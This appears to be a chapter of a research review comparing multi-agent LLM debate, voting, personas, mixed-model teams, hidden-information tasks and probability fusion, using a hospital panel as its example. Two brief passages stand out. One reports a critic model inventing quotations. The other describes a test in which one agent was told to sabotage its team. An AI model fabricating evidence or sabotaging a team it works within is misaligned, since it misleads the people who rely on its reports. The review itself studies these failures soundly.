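A fusion system can use a separate judge that has seen the agents' first answers but takes no part in the debate, so it has no earlier answer of its own to defend or abandon. If there are several judges, they should vote without conferring. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, human judges were right 63.0% of the time before discussing a debate with other judges and 62.2% afterwards. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to hold particular beliefs, had to reach a consensus.

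Assigning opposing answers makes sense when the agents' first answers really conflict. The hospital's clinician said that nine in ten flagged patients would be critically ill, and the statistician said 16%. A debate could reduce their disagreement to one calculation, 18 divided by 116, which a manager can do on a phone. The statistician and the lawyer don't conflict, because both of their analyses are sound. A program also shouldn't invent an opponent for an answer that no agent doubts. Hu and colleagues found that forced opposition usually lowered accuracy, while Elasky and colleagues got good results from critics that were free to agree.

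Verified quotations are the easiest part to adopt. Ordinary software can check whether a quoted sentence appears in the contract or the test report, and flag it if it doesn't. This check would have caught the quotations invented by the critic trained at Google DeepMind. It can't show that a genuine quotation is representative, so the other side needs a chance to quote the text around it.

The gains from hidden evidence mostly don't carry over to fusion systems. In a typical fusion system, the judge can read everything that the agents can, and it probably should, given Khan and colleagues' figures of 92.5% with the text and 75.6% with a debate. The case is different if each agent holds documents that the others lack. A fusion system may also have no reason to use a weak judge, since a developer who trusts the strongest model can let it judge. Safety researchers use weak judges to learn whether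 people could supervise models they don't trust.

The theorems apply even less to fusion systems, because they describe debaters trained to near-optimal play, while most fusion systems use ordinary models told to argue. In the experiments with assigned sides, one of the two answers was also always right, whereas a panel's answers may all be wrong.

The hospital's managers are more like the judges in these experiments than any model on the panel is. They are less expert in diagnostic statistics than the agents, and they may not have time to read the full contract. A short exchange with checked quotations and one calculation to verify could be more useful to them than a merged report, even if the agents' answers still differ at the end.

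## Do different domain perspectives supply different knowledge?

Three experts who each know something the others don't can reach an answer that none of them could reach alone. Confrontation is often justified by assuming that agents are like these experts, while voting is justified by treating them as repeated attempts by the same model. Which description fits depends on how the agents differ.

Domain perspectives can differ in their personas, the models they run on, and the evidence they hold. The hospital's clinician, lawyer and statistician received the same three documents, so if they also all run on one model, they differ only in persona.

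### When a conversation can add information

*PACE* states a condition under which no conversation can help an ideal reasoner. Call the right answer Y, the material that every agent receives X_shared, and the extra material that only agent i receives Xᵢ. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Whatever follows the vertical bar is already known. The proposition is that if

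I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) = 0,

then a transcript H of any length, under any rules of debate, satisfies

I(Y; H | X_shared) = 0.

If the agents' private material adds no information about the answer beyond the shared material, their messages to one another add none either.

An agent writes each message from the material it holds, the earlier messages, and random sampling that is independent of the answer. The transcript is therefore a processed version of the shared and private material. By the data processing inequality, which Tran and Kiela also used, processing cannot add information. Since the private material contains no information about the answer, the transcript cannot contain any either.

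*PACE* also shows that private material can be useful only in combination. Suppose three agents each see one fair coin toss, recorded as 1 or 0, and must say whether the number of 1s is odd. An agent that knows only its own toss has a 50% chance of being right. Two agents that pool their tosses do no better, because the answer still depends on the third toss, so the whole group can only guess if one agent doesn't share. A developer who tested each agent's material separately would wrongly conclude that none of it was useful.

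Like Tran and Kiela's argument, the proposition applies only to an ideal reader, and a real model can still gain from the extra computation in a debate. The supplier's report already implied everything the hospital's statistician told the clinician, but the statistician's calculation still corrected a serious mistake.

The proposition also applies to personas. The instruction "You are a lawyer" is private material, but it contains no facts about the contract. Agents running on the same model all have the same legal knowledge, so the persona can help only by making the model use knowledge it would otherwise leave unused. A different model may have been trained on facts that the first was not, so its training can supply private material.

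### Personas on one model

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested personas and mixed models against votes with the same number of generations. They used 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Each model answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists. In the standard debate, three copies of a model answered and then revised twice, which takes nine generations. The control was a vote among nine independent samples. These are the averages across all 23 models:

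| Task | One answer | Nine samples | Debate | Debate with varied personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% |
| Biographies (claims supported) | 54.6% | 64.6% | 55.6% | 51.8% |

Debate beat a single answer by three to seven points wherever there was room to improve. The vote did about as well as debate on three of the four benchmarks and significantly better on CommonsenseQA, while debate used 3.4 times as many tokens. The biography scores are less comparable because the control pooled claims from nine texts and debate pooled them from three.

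Two technical faults almost changed these results. In some long debates, the transcript filled the model's context window, and agents returned empty replies that counted as wrong. Fixing this reduced debate's average deficit from 1.84 points to 0.06. On GPQA-Diamond, a limit on reply length cut off the reasoning of some independent samples, which made debate seem to lead by 3.2 points. With the limit raised, debate trailed by 0.6. Either fault could easily go unnoticed in a study that reported only final scores.

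For the persona tests, Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unusual characters, such as a "Zen master communicating in koans". They measured the variety of a trio from the model's own internal representations. Each persona becomes a vector of length one, and the measure is the determinant of the table of similarities between them. If every two personas have the same similarity s, the determinant of a trio is

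1 − 3s² + 2s³,

which is about 0.90 when s = 0.2 and 0.03 when s = 0.9. The researchers ranked all 19,600 possible trios for each model and tested 11 of them, from the most alike to the most varied. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a debate without personas:

| Trio | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most alike | −4.3 | −4.2 | −7.3 |
| Most varied | −2.7 | −1.3 | −4.4 |

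Ferreira and colleagues conclude that using personas lowers accuracy, and that using varied personas recovers part of the loss. They suggest that maintaining an assigned character leaves a small model with less capacity for answering the question. This explanation is supported by their findings that the loss was smaller for stronger models and that the length of a persona's description explained little of its effect.

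The conclusion is plausible for these personas but too broad as a general rule, because the instructions in a persona evidently matter a great deal. The most similar trios consisted of near-identical evaluators told to attend to a single measure, which is a poor instruction for answering exam questions whether one agent receives it or three. The effects of individual personas spanned 21 points. The most varied trio raised Phi-4's arithmetic score from 66% to 93% and cut Ministral 3 8B's from 96% to 54%.

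Varied personas did not produce more varied answers, which is the more useful result for a panel of experts. Agents disagreed in the first round about as often with nearly identical personas as with personas that were as different as possible. Similarly, Liu found that five expert personas chose the same option on 19 of 20 questions.

These characters represent styles of thinking rather than fields. A clinician persona might draw out medical knowledge on a medical question, but a Zen master has no special knowledge of school mathematics. Earlier experiments with fields by Du and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues gave slightly better results, but the gains amounted to a few questions and could be due to chance. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates among open models with up to 120 billion parameters and found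 that explicit roles had no detectable effect on how often the debates failed.

Stronger models may lose less from personas, or even gain. Llama 4 Scout, the largest model that Ferreira and colleagues tested, scored 87% on MMLU with varied personas and 83% with a vote of nine. On CommonsenseQA, it scored 91% with personas and 89% with the vote. This evidence is weak because it comes from one model and 100 questions per test, and it can't show how the leading models of late 2026 respond to domain personas.

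Access to documents made a much larger difference than roles did. On two sets of questions that require connecting several facts, Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly improve results. Retrieval should be expected to help on questions that depend on specific facts, and it would probably help a single agent too. Still, a developer who wants a more knowledgeable "lawyer" will probably get further by giving the agent the relevant statutes than by describing its role in more detail.

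### Teams of different models

Different models are the remedy that Zhang and colleagues recommended for the poor results of debate among copies. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three models, each from a different family or generation. They compared a three-round debate with a vote among nine samples, three from each member. They also sorted the models into strong, middling and weak by their accuracy alone:

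| Team | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|
| All strong | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| All middling | 87.0% | 88.2% |
| All weak | 75.6% | 76.7% |
| All 80 teams | 88.4% | 89.4% |

Over all teams, debate scored 1.04 points lower than voting (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61). On a second set of questions, it scored 0.93 points lower. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy increased voting's lead to 1.35 points on both sets, even though the second set was not used to set the weights. However, debate did slightly better than voting for teams of only strong models, and 2.8 points better on MMLU for five-agent teams of four models in which the weakest model appeared twice.

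The models had different strengths, and the teams benefited from combining them. In 19 combinations of team and task, a team of weak and middling models beat its best member by at least ten points after debate. But voting captured this benefit at least as well. In those 19 cases, debate beat the best member by 13.5 points on average, and voting beat it by 16.4.

During the debates, agents also corrected errors more often than they introduced them, changing from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. When most of the first answers were wrong, mixed teams overturned the majority 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for copies of one model. This is among the best evidence that different models can supply each other with useful information. But part of the gap may come from the initial answers rather than the debate. When most copies of one model are wrong, the remaining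 copy is likely to share their mistake, so there may be no right answer for the others to adopt. In a mixed team, the outvoted agent may be the strongest model.

Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, average accuracy was 84.6% for a vote on the three first answers, 87.2% after one exchange, and between 87.0% and 87.5% after two to four. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy peaked at 81.0% after one exchange and fell to 78.6% after four. If the models had a lot of complementary knowledge to share, later exchanges should have added more. One exchange also doubles the number of generated answers, which by itself makes a vote more accurate.

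### Variety against quality

A new member can make a panel more varied but less accurate, because independent errors can't make up for a large difference in quality. Suppose three copies of a model are each right 80% of the time and always fail together, so their majority vote is also right 80% of the time. Three different models with independent errors, each right 65% of the time, reach only 71.8% by voting. They would each need to be right about 71% of the time to match the copies.

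*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) examined this trade-off with Self-MoA, a method in which the aggregator receives several answers from the single best model instead of one from each of several models. Self-MoA usually did better than the mixed version, because including weaker models lowered the average quality of the answers. In the original Mixture-of-Agents experiments, however, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat did better when it merged answers from six models than when it merged six of its own. The two findings are compatible, because a model can gain from partners that are at least as good as itself but lose from partners that are much worse.

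Even when errors become less alike, accuracy may not improve. *PACE* combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B on 250 questions. The correlation between the agents' correctness fell by 0.175 compared with copies of one model, but the accuracy of their vote rose by only 0.3 points. Wei and colleagues found a related problem in mixed panels of AI reviewers, where even models from different developers shared many blind spots.

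### Do models from different cultures complement each other?

Models trained on different languages may have complementary knowledge of social customs. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in all 21 possible pairs. Two models were mainly English, three combined English with Korean or Chinese, and two covered many languages. The models had to classify the behaviour in about 2,600 stories, each set in one of 75 countries, as following local etiquette, breaking it, or doing neither.

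Two agents answered, exchanged comments once and answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, decided. These are average accuracies:

| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One small model | 66.9% |
| One small model, revising alone | 68.9% |
| Small models after debating | 71.7% |
| Debate, with Gemma 2 27B settling disagreements | 76.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B alone | 79.2% |

Having the models debate each other added almost three points over having them revise alone. Adding the judge brought a larger gain, but the judge, Gemma 2 27B, did better by itself than the average debate it judged, so someone who can run it would usually have no reason to hold the debate. The main comparison also doesn't include a vote using the same number of generations. The debates made accuracy slightly more even across cultures. Regional accuracy averaged 97.2% of accuracy for English-speaking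 countries, compared with 96.9% when the models revised alone.

Ki and colleagues argue that models have complementary knowledge because at least one model in a pair was right 81.9% of the time on average, compared with 67% for a single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the figure for pairs would have been about 89%, so their mistakes partly overlapped. These averages imply a correlation of roughly 0.3 between the models' errors.

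Pairs of models varied widely in how much their errors overlapped. Llama 3 and Aya 23 were both wrong on 27.1% of stories. Independent errors would give 12.4%, so the overlap implies a correlation of 0.64. EXAONE 3 and Aya 23 were both wrong on only 8.4%, less than independence would predict. Differences between developers are therefore a poor guide to how much two models' errors overlap, and anyone combining models would have to measure the overlap on the questions at hand.

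Even a low overlap doesn't prove that the models have different knowledge. A program that always answered "yes" would be right on 35.8% of these stories, and one that always answered "no" would be right on 33.2%. At least one of them would be right on 69.0%, though neither uses any information about any country. Two models would look complementary for the same reason if one leaned toward "yes" and the other toward "no".

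A more serious problem with treating this as a test of cultural knowledge is that every agent received the relevant rule of etiquette before the debate. Adding that rule had raised the models' average accuracy from 48.6% to 66.9%, a much larger gain than the debate brought. The agents therefore already shared the most important cultural fact and mainly had to apply it. A debate without the rule would be a better test of whether one model can supply knowledge that another lacks.

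### Evidence that the agents must pool

When agents hold different facts, the redundancy proposition no longer rules out a gain. The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the standard test, the hidden profile, for human groups in 1985. In a hidden profile, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the right one emerges only when members pool the facts that they hold individually. Human groups often fail this test. Members tend to discuss what they all know, which reinforces their first impression.

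Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models. In one of them, four agents must choose between West City, East Town and North Hill:

| Who knows it | Fact |
|---|---|
| Everyone | A bridge leads to West City, where hotels have supplies ready |
| Everyone | A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers |
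| Everyone | A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, where a school is usable but lacks privacy |
| Everyone | A mudslide blocks the walking trails |
| Agent 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| Agent 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| Agent 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| Agent 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck |

North Hill looks worst from the shared facts alone. But the facts about the river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and those about the truck and the fire rule out the tunnel. The only route left is the driveway to North Hill. As in the coin example, one fact from a pair means little without the other. The agents don't know that their information differs.

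On three hand-written tasks, including this one, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards. When everyone had all the facts, they chose correctly 60.4% of the time. GPT-4.1 agents scored 0.8% before discussion, 23.3% after it and 73.3% with all the facts.

Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, agents with the evidence split among them averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the evidence averaged 80.7%. Part of this gap is built into the benchmark. GPT-4.1 generated 57 of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those on which it scored at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% with some of them. They didn't select tasks by the score after discussion, so that low score was not built into the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts. How well a model solved the tasks alone did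 not reliably predict how well its agents worked together.

Larger groups did worse. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 34.8 points in groups of three but by only 0.6 points in groups of seven. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the tasks differed between group sizes, but adding experts doesn't guarantee that the group will use their knowledge.

The agents failed mainly at sharing facts. When Li and colleagues made every agent state everything it knew in the first round, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could evidently draw the right conclusion once they had the facts. Merely telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was less effective, scoring 46.7% on the three hand-written tasks.

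Making one of four agents argue against the others had mixed effects. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2%, perhaps because it delayed agreement, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 88.9% to 30.6%. A dissenter can give a group more time to share facts, but it mostly hinders a group that is already sharing them.

A simple schedule worked better. In two rounds, each agent had to share one or two facts relevant to the decision and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Then it summarised the strongest evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 scored 80.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 74.3%. These scores are high, but the baselines on the same 18 tasks are suspiciously low. Gemini 2.5 Flash's baseline score was 17.3% on these tasks, compared with 55.0% on the full benchmark, even though 15 of the 18 were randomly sampled from that benchmark. The improvement may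 therefore be smaller than it appears.

A hospital could accidentally create a hidden profile by giving each agent only the documents in its own field, so that the statistician gets the supplier's report, the clinician gets the patient records and the lawyer gets the contract. The statistician might then never learn that the hospital's patients are much older than the supplier's test patients, because the clinician sees no reason to mention their age. If the documents fit into one prompt, every agent should have all of them. If privacy rules or length prevent that, each agent should list its relevant facts before any agent makes a recommendation.

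### Debate below the level of guessing

*PACE* ran a similar test with votes and a placebo as controls. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B chose among four candidates in 200 cases. All five copies saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, the decoy. Six more criteria favoured the right one, but each copy saw only two of those.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
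| Placebo debate, with messages about other cases | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Debate with split evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote of 5 with split evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote of 30 with split evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |

The votes scored far below the 25% expected from random guessing because most agents preferred the decoy, and a larger vote makes the most popular answer more likely to win. Debate scored 17 points higher than a vote of 30 that used almost the same compute, which at first suggests that communication helped.

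The placebo makes that reading doubtful, because agents who read irrelevant messages did better than agents who read messages about their own case. When all four of an agent's peers also named the decoy, the agent abandoned it 4.4% of the time in the real debate and 63.0% of the time in the placebo. Irrelevant text apparently made the agents choose almost at random, which was an improvement. The real messages mostly supported the decoy. In only 6% of cases did every agent mention all of its private criteria.

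The placebo used about 50% more tokens than the real debate, so the comparison between them is not exact. Token use doesn't weaken the comparison with a single fully informed agent, which was five times as accurate and used about 3% of the tokens. DeepSeek-R1 14B, a model trained for longer reasoning, did no better at sharing evidence. In 50 cases, it scored 100% with all the evidence and 0% when agents had to pool it. It put 94% of its text into private reasoning that the other agents couldn't read.

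### Steering the discussion toward missing facts

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, tried to solve the problem with a controller, a program that decides which agent speaks next and what to ask it. After every message, each agent reports a probability for each answer. From these probabilities and the transcript, the controller estimates how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message added new facts or repeated known ones, how long the discussion is, and whether agreement is forming too early.

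It then asks an agent to challenge the leading answer, clarify a disagreement, supply a fact that nobody has mentioned, or contribute after speaking little. Challenges and clarifications go to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's average. Requests for evidence go to the agent that has spoken least, because it is the most likely to have something left to say.

As a statistical safeguard, the system also simulates the alternative requests and calculates the proposed request's regret, which is how much worse its immediate result scores than the best alternative's. It uses past discussions to set a threshold that a new proposal's regret should stay below with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the regret exceeds the threshold, the system substitutes a better-scoring request. The guarantee covers only the controller's own score, which rewards confident, agreeing agents and new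 evidence, so the final answer can still be wrong.

On HiddenBench, Consilience's best controller, a set of fixed rules, averaged 83% across 12 models. Agents that took turns averaged 26%, and single agents with all the evidence averaged 70%. The Consilience and turn-taking scores may not cover the same tasks, because every Consilience score is a multiple of 1/45, while the turn-taking scores fit the full set of 65 tasks. But even if the turn-taking agents had failed all 20 missing tasks, they would have averaged at most about 39% on the other 45, so the difference in tasks can't explain most of the gain.

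The controlled discussions beat fully informed single agents with 11 of the 12 models. This is consistent with the redundancy proposition, since a discussion can't contain more evidence than its members hold between them. The more likely explanation is that small models overlook facts in a long list and do better when the facts arrive one at a time. Qwen3-1.7B scored 27% with all the evidence and 64% in a discussion steered by the fixed rules. The single agents also couldn't revise their answers, so the discussions' extra computation may explain part of the difference.

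Babu and colleagues did not compare their controller with the simplest remedy, which is to have every agent list its facts at the start. The requests also included an instruction to look for facts that nobody had mentioned, which the turn-taking agents apparently did not receive. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement required a controller.

A further test removed each type of request in turn. Accuracy fell most without the request that brought in agents who had spoken little. It also fell substantially without the request for new facts, but only modestly without the challenge to the leading answer. Even when agents knew different things, asking them what they knew helped more than asking them to challenge the leading answer.

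## Can the group recognise the best answer and use it?

A group can contain the right answer and still give a wrong one. To avoid this, it has to recognise the best answer and adopt it. Supporters of confrontation expect argument to achieve both, while the conformity view predicts that a well-informed agent will often lose to a majority.

### Teams that know who the expert is

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) measured the two steps separately. Four agents each answered alone, then stated their answers in random order and held four rounds of discussion. Each then gave a final answer, and the program took a majority vote.

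Three of the tasks came from research on human teams. In two, the agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, a hidden profile, they rank four candidates in a student election. The error is the sum of the distances between each item's place in the team's ranking and its correct place. One agent, the expert, received the information behind the correct ranking. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, or two copies of each. These are the average errors:

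| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert unnamed | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Election | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Four experts together did about as well as one, so discussion alone didn't make good answers worse. Errors rose when three of the four agents lacked the expert's information.

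Telling the team who the expert was made almost no difference on the survival tasks. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is using expertise, since the teams did badly even when they didn't have to identify the expert. The election results support this conclusion less well, because naming the expert removed more than two fifths of the team's extra error. When the hidden facts were spread over all four agents, telling the team who knew what removed about half.

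The prompt that named the expert already told the agents to start from the expert's complete ranking, change it only for a specific reason, and avoid averaging. An automated search for better wording then produced a prompt that said the safest strategy was to copy the expert exactly. This cut the error on the moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. Pappu and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that wording isn't the bottleneck, but the new wording closed two thirds of the original gap. However, it worked by discouraging discussion. A developer who already knows which agent is the expert can simply use that agent's answer.

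### Compromise, team size and sabotage

The transcripts suggest why the experts lost. In one moon discussion, the expert ranked a heating unit low because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more had larger errors relative to the expert, with correlations of 0.55 on the moon task and 0.69 on the election. Teams whose other agents deferred more to the expert had smaller errors. The pattern was not statistically significant on the yacht task, and correlations can't prove that compromise caused the errors. Compromise is also easier in a ranking than on a multiple-choice question, because a ranking usually has a place halfway between two proposals and a multiple-choice question has no middle option.

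Compromise by averaging helps when every agent has a partly independent estimate, but hurts when one agent knows the answer and the others are guessing. If the true value is 100 and three agents estimate 70, 90 and 150, their average of 103 is closer than any of their estimates. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found this kind of benefit in Fermi estimation, the rough calculation of unknown quantities, where a team of five small models beat its members. On tasks where one correct solution is enough, mixed teams did no better than their strongest member.

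On all three of Pappu and colleagues' tasks, teams fell further behind the expert as they grew from two agents to four to eight. This is partly because each team had only one expert, so the informed share of the group shrank from a half to an eighth. Similarly, if the hospital added three generalists to its panel, the statistician would have one vote in six.

Pappu and colleagues did not test people themselves, but they contrast these results with earlier studies in which human teams matched their best member once they knew who it was. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compares the two kinds of group more closely and finds more similarity. In both, discussion helped the average member more often than it protected the best one. But the language models, which were small, conformed more, settled earlier and used less of the information that only one member had. Even a perfect signal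 of which agents deserved confidence did not remove the problem.

The tendency to compromise may protect a team from sabotage. In a separate test, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. The team's error barely rose on either survival task. The researchers suggest that discussion dilutes a saboteur's influence just as it dilutes an expert's. This is plausible, but they ran each condition only three times, and no team had both an expert and a saboteur. A team told to copy the named expert would lose this protection if the wrong agent were named. Agents can't check whether such a label is correct, and an invented track record sways them too.

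### Discussion among unequal models

Pappu and colleagues also gave teams of four different models 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. SimpleQA asks for short facts, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very difficult academic questions. Nobody told these teams which model was best:

| Benchmark | Vote, no discussion | Team discussion | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
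| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 63.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

The last column is the baseline for the paper's best-known result, that teams fall 6.3% to 41.1% short of their "best member". On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, (47.5 − 28.0) / 47.5 is 41%, though no member scored 47.5%. To reach that score, a team would have to pick the right answer every time any member had it, even by luck. On questions with four options, four agents guessing at random would include a right answer 68% of the time.

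The teams scored within two points of the best single model on four benchmarks and 10.5 points below it on MATH-500. They beat a plain vote on all five. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 was right 29% of the time and its partners 12.5% to 15%. The vote lost GPT-5's advantage, but discussion recovered nearly all of it, so the agents must often have recognised the better answer. This is good evidence that discussion can stop weaker models from outvoting a stronger one, although it took several times as many generations as the vote, and using GPT-5 alone would have taken even fewer.

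Naming an expert for each question raised the scores further, to 60% on SimpleQA and 36% on Humanity's Last Exam. But the researchers used the answer key to choose the expert, and in the SimpleQA prompt they told agents that the expert's first answer was known to be correct. The gain shows that agents will defer when the instruction is strong enough, but the method can't be used on questions whose answers aren't already known.

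### Voting rules and consensus rules

The rule for settling a disagreement can also affect whether the best answer survives. Kaesberg and colleagues compared four voting rules and three consensus rules, mainly with three expert personas running on Llama 3 8B. Their voting procedure has three steps:

1. The agents discuss the question for three rounds.
2. They vote on the proposed solutions, using one of the ballots described earlier.
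3. If there is a tie, they discuss for another round and vote again, stopping after round five.

The consensus procedure can finish much sooner:

1. One agent proposes a solution, and each later speaker says whether it agrees with the previous message and may offer a revision.
2. The process stops once the required share of agents agrees.
3. Otherwise the agents begin another round.

These are the average scores for each family of rules, leaving out approval voting:

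| Test | One step-by-step answer | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for the first three tests, which mainly need knowledge, and voting for the other three, which mainly need reasoning. The evidence for consensus on the knowledge tests is weak, since the differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Voting's advantage in reasoning comes from two of the three tests. On MuSR, voting nearly doubled the score, a surprisingly large effect for a voting rule.

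Voting also took more discussion than consensus, averaging 3.4 rounds against 1.4, so agents under a consensus rule usually accepted one of the first proposals. The quicker consensus groups were better at handling SQuAD questions whose passage didn't contain the answer, and stricter consensus rules did better still.

Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases, because the agents often approved every answer and the ballots ended in ties.

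The way a program counts the final answers usually matters less. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna recounted the same answers under five rules, two of which weighted votes by confidence. The largest change, 5.0 percentage points, came from taking the single most confident answer.

### Overturning a majority

A debate transcript may contain signs that the majority is wrong. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, trained a program to find them:

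1. Three different models answer separately and then debate for two rounds, saying each time whether they have changed their answers and why.
2. If they end with a two-to-one split, the program calculates 22 features of the debate. Ten describe behaviour, such as whether the minority agent held its position and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the pattern of votes, and eight come from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments.
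3. A classifier made of many small decision trees estimates the probability that the minority is right.
4. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the program adopts the minority's answer. Otherwise the majority's answer stands.

He and colleagues tested this on 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. The agents split on 686 of them, and the minority was right in 175 of those cases. The program overturned 48 majorities, 39 correctly and nine wrongly, for a net gain of 30 answers, or 1.7 percentage points. GPT-4o, judging the same debates, overturned too many majorities. It was right in 70 cases and wrong in 94, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

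The judge may not have done that badly. He and colleagues treat the majority as right in all 511 splits where the minority was wrong, but sometimes both sides must have been wrong, and overturning the majority then loses no correct answer. If the majority had been right in all 511, their totals would imply that unanimous answers were right only 74% of the time, no more often than the majority in a split.

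The classifier's gain may also be too high because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions on which they scored the method. With the best single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points. Eleven of the 39 correct reversals also came from 137 GSM8K problems, on which the majority was right 70.8% of the time. Choi and colleagues got 94.0% on GSM8K from a vote among five copies of a small model, so these problems may have been unusually hard, or the scoring may have marked some right answers wrong.

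The most informative features were the numbers of endorsements each side received. A hospital could easily record these counts, but it would need hundreds of past disagreements with known outcomes to train the classifier.

### Combining probabilities instead of text

A vote ignores how sure each agent is. Suppose two agents give option A a probability of 55% and a third gives option B a probability of 95%. A vote chooses A, but averaging the probabilities gives 38% for A and 62% for B. Averaging is better here if the third agent has good reason to be confident.

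Mehrabi, Haeri Boroujeni and Razi (2026), in *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts*, combine probabilities with a factor graph, a network borrowed from error correction in communications. The models never read one another's text:

1. Each model reads a multiple-choice question once, and the program records its probability for every option.
2. If all the models favour the same option, the program combines their probabilities at once.
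3. If they disagree, it first flattens the probabilities, because a model that is almost certain would barely respond to the others.
4. A set of checks turns the other models' probabilities into numerical messages. Models get more weight if they have a good record in the subject, if their confidence has matched their accuracy, or if they clearly prefer one option.
5. Each model's probabilities shift in response to the messages, and the program repeats steps 4 and 5.
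6. The program takes a weighted average and chooses the option with the highest probability.

Step 5 protects the strongest model. In its simplest form, the weight that model i gives to the messages is

αᵢ = 1 − Eᵢcᵢ / (E₁c₁ + … + Eₙcₙ),

where c is the model's highest probability for any option and E is its past accuracy in the subject divided by its past error rate. Suppose three models have accuracies of 80%, 60% and 50%, which gives E values of 4, 1.5 and 1, and confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The products are 3.6, 0.9 and 0.5. The strongest model then gives the messages a weight of only 0.28, while the others give them 0.82 and 0.90.

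An ordinary majority vote can do worse than the best model in the group. Mehrabi and colleagues prove that this happens with three models whose errors are independent if one is right 80% of the time and the other two are each right less than 66.7% of the time.

They tested the method with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, some of them specialised in fields such as medicine and law:

| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MedMCQA (medicine) |
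|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 77.6% | 53.9% | 33.8% | 55.2% |
| Majority vote | 73.5% | 51.0% | 37.3% | 57.5% |
| Debate | 72.5% | 47.1% | 29.3% | 53.1% |
| Model with the best record for each question | 77.3% | 52.3% | 40.6% | 59.2% |
| Factor graph | 79.8% | 55.4% | 43.6% | 62.8% |

On GPQA and MedMCQA, choosing the model with the best record on each subject accounts for more than half of the factor graph's lead over the best single model. Knowing which model to trust was therefore at least as valuable as exchanging messages. The factor graph used 357 tokens per MMLU-Pro question, compared with about 56,000 for Mixture-of-Agents.

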